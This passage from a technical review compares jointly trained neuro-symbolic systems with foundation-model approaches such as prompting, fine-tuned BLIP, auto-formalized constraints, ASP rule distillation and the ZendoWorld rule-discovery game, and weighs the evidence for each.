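The paper offers its other two pitfalls as explanations for why Scallop stayed ahead on some tasks. The data pitfall is that a trained network picks up the peculiarities of its dataset. In one example, an ambiguous 2 looked more like a 1. Gemini read it as a 1, and Scallop correctly read it as a 2. The paper suggests that Scallop had memorised the image, but Scallop may instead have learned how people in this collection write their 2s, which would be a useful skill.

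A test with noisy images is better evidence. When the researchers added 3% random noise, the trained system's accuracy on the formulas fell by 21 percentage points, while accuracy with prompting fell by 6. On the leaves, the drops were 11 and 6 points respectively. The trained systems would still have been ahead on both tasks after losses of this size. On the sums, however, noise that was barely visible was enough to put Scallop behind prompting.

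The program pitfall is the "symbol hallucination" described earlier, where the answer is right but the symbols are wrong. Among the questions in the paper that Scallop got right and prompted Gemini got wrong, Scallop had the correct symbols for 14% on CLEVR and for none on CLUTRR.

The leaf data had no ground-truth concept labels, so ten people judged 45 of Scallop's predictions about edges, shapes and textures. They rejected 59% of the edges, 60% of the shapes and 47% of the textures. They often disagreed with one another, and on texture their agreement was hardly better than chance. These judgments cast doubt on whether Scallop's symbols describe what is visible, but they don't establish that Gemini's were right. Scallop is still the better choice for identifying species, since it did so correctly far more often than Gemini, but there is less reason to prefer it if the symbols are to be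 used as an explanation.

A program can still help a large pre-trained model. On CLUTRR, Gemini with a program stayed accurate as questions required more steps, while Gemini reasoning in words alone did worse.

### One labelled image per card

An earlier system, NeSyGPT, also learned the rules. In *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, by continuing its training on a small set of examples for the task. BLIP learned to answer questions such as "which suit is this?" If its answer wasn't on the list of possible concepts, the system used the listed concept with the closest spelling. ILASP or FastLAS then learned an answer set program from BLIP's answers and the task labels.

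For digit addition, ten labelled images and 50 labelled sums were enough to find the correct rule in all five runs. Even9Plus needed only 20 task labels. With so few labelled images, BLIP still misread many digits (even with 100, it read only 92% correctly), but the rule learner could treat the mistakes as noise.

The clearest advantage was on a card game in which the highest card of the first player's suit wins. With ten players, the cards have about 57 million billion possible readings, far too many for a method that reasons backwards from the winner, and NSIL timed out. With one labelled image for each of the 52 cards, BLIP recognised more than 98% of cards, and the rule learner needed only ten labelled games.

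Cunnington and colleagues gave NSIL the same total number of labels, but all of them were task labels. A sum gives much less information about digits than a concept label does, and the experiments in the NSIL paper used thousands of examples. The result is therefore a good reason to label a few images when that is easy, but it is a weaker test of how well NSIL does with the kind and amount of data it was designed for.

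Harder images also needed many more labels. For 38 classes of healthy and diseased plants, 380 labelled images gave 88% accuracy, and it took 3,800 to reach 99%. NeSyGPT classified 98.5% of CLEVR scenes correctly after training on descriptions of 70,000 scenes. With 9,000, this fell to about 87%, and BLIP described every object correctly in only 41% of scenes.

### Rules written from a description

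Language models can also supply the symbolic rules. Cunnington and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, which wrote a correct program for addition but failed on Even9Plus, probably because that task was rare or absent in its training data. More recent models do better, at least when given a description of the rule.

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, introduced auto-nesy-bench, a set of 18 tasks in which a language model receives a description of a constraint and a list of variables and has to write the constraint as a logical formula. To score the result, they count which combinations of values the formula allows. Suppose the description is "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, and this constraint excludes only one of them. A model that forgets about the road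 and writes "if the light is green, the car moves forward" excludes two:

| | Allowed by the true constraint | Excluded by the true constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the model's formula | 6 | 0 |
| Excluded by the model's formula | 1 | 1 |

The formula has a precision of 1, because everything it allows is valid, and a recall of 6/7 (0.86), which gives an F1 of 0.92. Despite the high F1, a system that strictly enforces the formula can never predict the one valid combination it excludes, in which the car stops at a green light because the road is blocked. The benchmark therefore also records whether a formula is too strict, too permissive or both, and how many combinations it allows compared with the true one.

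The best of the 11 open models, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.79 with detailed descriptions, and the worst had 0.04. Averaged over all models, F1 was 0.46 with detailed descriptions and 0.33 with less detailed ones. Models did better when they wrote Python code with a constraint library (0.58) than when they wrote the formula directly in words (0.33).

With the best settings, gpt-oss-120b wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas were logically equivalent to the expert's. Two smaller models failed to produce a usable formula for six and seven of the tasks, respectively. Bortolotti and colleagues then trained networks with the generated formulas. On average, F1 was less than 0.03 lower than with the expert's formulas, but on single tasks it was up to 0.09 lower even when the two formulas were equivalent. Since equivalent formulas have the same meaning, these differences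 probably come from the training or from how the software represented the formula. One formula wrongly allowed some invalid combinations but did little harm, perhaps because the network learned from the data to avoid them.

These results are about translation, because the description already contains the rule. The researchers supplied the variables to test rule writing separately from symbol recognition, which other studies had found difficult for open models.

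### Filling a gap in a program

A language model gets less help if it sees examples of what a rule should do instead of a description. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, tested this with programs that answer questions about images. Each program was correct, but they deleted every rule that mentioned a certain operation, such as "same color" or "shortest path". The system then tried to restore it:

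1. The language model receives the remaining program and one example, consisting of a scene, a question and the right answer, and proposes several sets of rules.
2. An ASP solver runs each proposal. If there is a syntax error or a wrong answer, the model gets the solver's output and can try again.
3. The system keeps a proposal only if all earlier examples still come out right.

The second check catches errors like one where the model was supposed to write a rule testing whether an object has a given property, but its rule also required the object to be burnt. The last check catches rules that fit one example by accident.

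Gemini 3 Pro restored the programs almost perfectly with at most ten examples for each operation. Its average accuracy was 99.9% on everyday photographs, 100% on CLEVR scenes and 98.5% on maps of transit networks. The averages for weaker models overstate their contribution, because when a model produced no new rules for an operation, the average includes the accuracy of the program with the rules still missing. LLaMA 3 scored 86.8% on the transit maps, although it produced no new rules for most of the operations.

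The images and questions had already been converted into correct logical facts, so perception played no part. The question also named the missing operation. A name like "shortestPath" indicates what the rule should do, so the model mainly has to express it in the right vocabulary. Eiter and colleagues write that their approach "does not perform learning" and that it draws on knowledge already present in the language model.

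### Finding a rule that nobody describes

The most direct test of discovery is a game in which no text reveals the rule. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), a hidden rule determines which computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids count as positive, such as those with an odd number of flat wedges. The player starts with one positive and one negative scene, then builds new scenes and predicts their labels. After a correct prediction, the player may guess the rule. If the guess is wrong, the player sees a counterexample. The game ends after 30 scenes.

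There were 22 games and four AI players. The first player combined a vision network trained for these scenes with a program that searches for the shortest rules consistent with the examples. The second was GPT-5 mini, which proposed rules directly from the scenes. The third used the method from *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), in which a vision-language model extracts symbols from a few labelled images and a search then finds a program that separates them. This method is the closest substitute for joint learning, since it needs neither concept labels nor training for the task. The fourth kept a set of possible rules written by a language model and updated their probabilities. The last column shows the results when the players received a correct symbolic description of each scene.

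| Player | Games won, images | Games won, correct symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Trained vision network and rule search | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 44.5% | 57.6% |
| Symbols from GPT-5 mini, then program search | 18.2% | 48.5% |
| Set of rules with probabilities | 13.6% | 24.2% |
| People (six of the games) | 73.3% | – |

Perception explains much of the third player's difficulty, since its success rate more than doubled when it was given correct symbols. For GPT-5 mini alone, finding the rule was the bigger problem, since it still lost over 40% of the games with perfect information about the scenes. The players based on language models also tended to build scenes that ruled out fewer of the remaining possibilities than random scenes would have.

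Using larger models didn't change the results much. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone won 45.5% of the games and Claude Opus 4.8 alone won 18.2%. With program search, each won 36.4%. These figures seem to come from a single run of 22 games, so the difference between eight wins and ten means little. But the gap between these models and the trained system is too large to be due to chance.

This result is not a victory for joint training, because the researchers trained the winning system's vision network on 54,252 images with labels for every object and gave its search a language designed for this kind of rule. The system lost only the game with the rule "same number of blue pieces and red pieces", because the researchers had deliberately left "same number" out of its language. Seven of the ten people who played that game solved it.

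Like the shortcut experiments, the game also shows that good predictions don't guarantee correct rules. The player with the set of rules predicted labels most accurately, at 75%, but won the fewest games.

A network can also be pre-trained to find rules, rather than pre-trained on text or images. Phua (2026), in *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free*, trained one on artificial examples with 6 to 12 yes-or-no variables and then applied it to 19 real datasets without further training. Its rules averaged 76.2% accuracy, while decision trees trained on each dataset averaged 89.5%. On one classic puzzle, it returned the same correct clause in all eight runs. The network discovers rules from data, but it needs another source for the symbols.

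### Which objections hold up?

Foundation models misidentified symbols in the tests with digits, leaves and Zendo scenes, which is an argument for joint training. For familiar objects, this problem is probably temporary. NeSyGPT needed only one labelled image per card to correct most such errors. Joint training doesn't reliably avoid these errors either, as the parity experiments showed. Tiwari and Finzel use a few concept labels for this reason, arguing that fully unsupervised methods often miss the concepts that people care about.

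Another objection is that some inputs have no ready-made concepts. A foundation model can recognise a red cube, but it may have no name for a pattern in a particular machine's readings. This is plausible, and *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* accepts that prompting will fail in specialised fields with little pre-training data, where it recommends fine-tuning. But the evidence is only indirect. The leaf task comes closest to testing this, but leaf edges and shapes have names, and the task was hard partly because the photographs didn't show them clearly. A proper test would use concepts that nobody has named, such as the recurring fragments of heart signals that NeurRL found.

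The best-supported objection is that writing down a known rule differs from discovering one. Language models were nearly perfect when a description or familiar name indicated what the rule should do, but much less reliable in ZendoWorld, where they had only examples. They could sometimes discover rules, though. GPT-5 found the divisibility rules that γILP missed, and GPT-5 mini won almost half of its Zendo games. On present evidence, it is safer to find the rule with a search program and use the language model to supply symbols or suggest vocabulary.

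*Playing ZendoWorld* identifies a remaining problem with this division of labour in its own best player. If perception is complete before the search for rules begins, the list of concepts limits what the system can detect. A joint learner could in principle go back to the images and look for a distinction that would allow a better rule. Most existing joint learners can't do this fully, because the designer fixes the list of concepts or at least the number of symbols.

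A more practical reason to train a small network is that it takes less computation. GPT-5 mini and the other language-model players used about 155 million tokens (pieces of text) for 330 games, whereas DSL learned to read digits and add them in under a minute and needs only a small network after training. None of these studies compares a current foundation model with DSL or NeuralFastLAS on the same data, with the rules unknown and the same number of labels for both.
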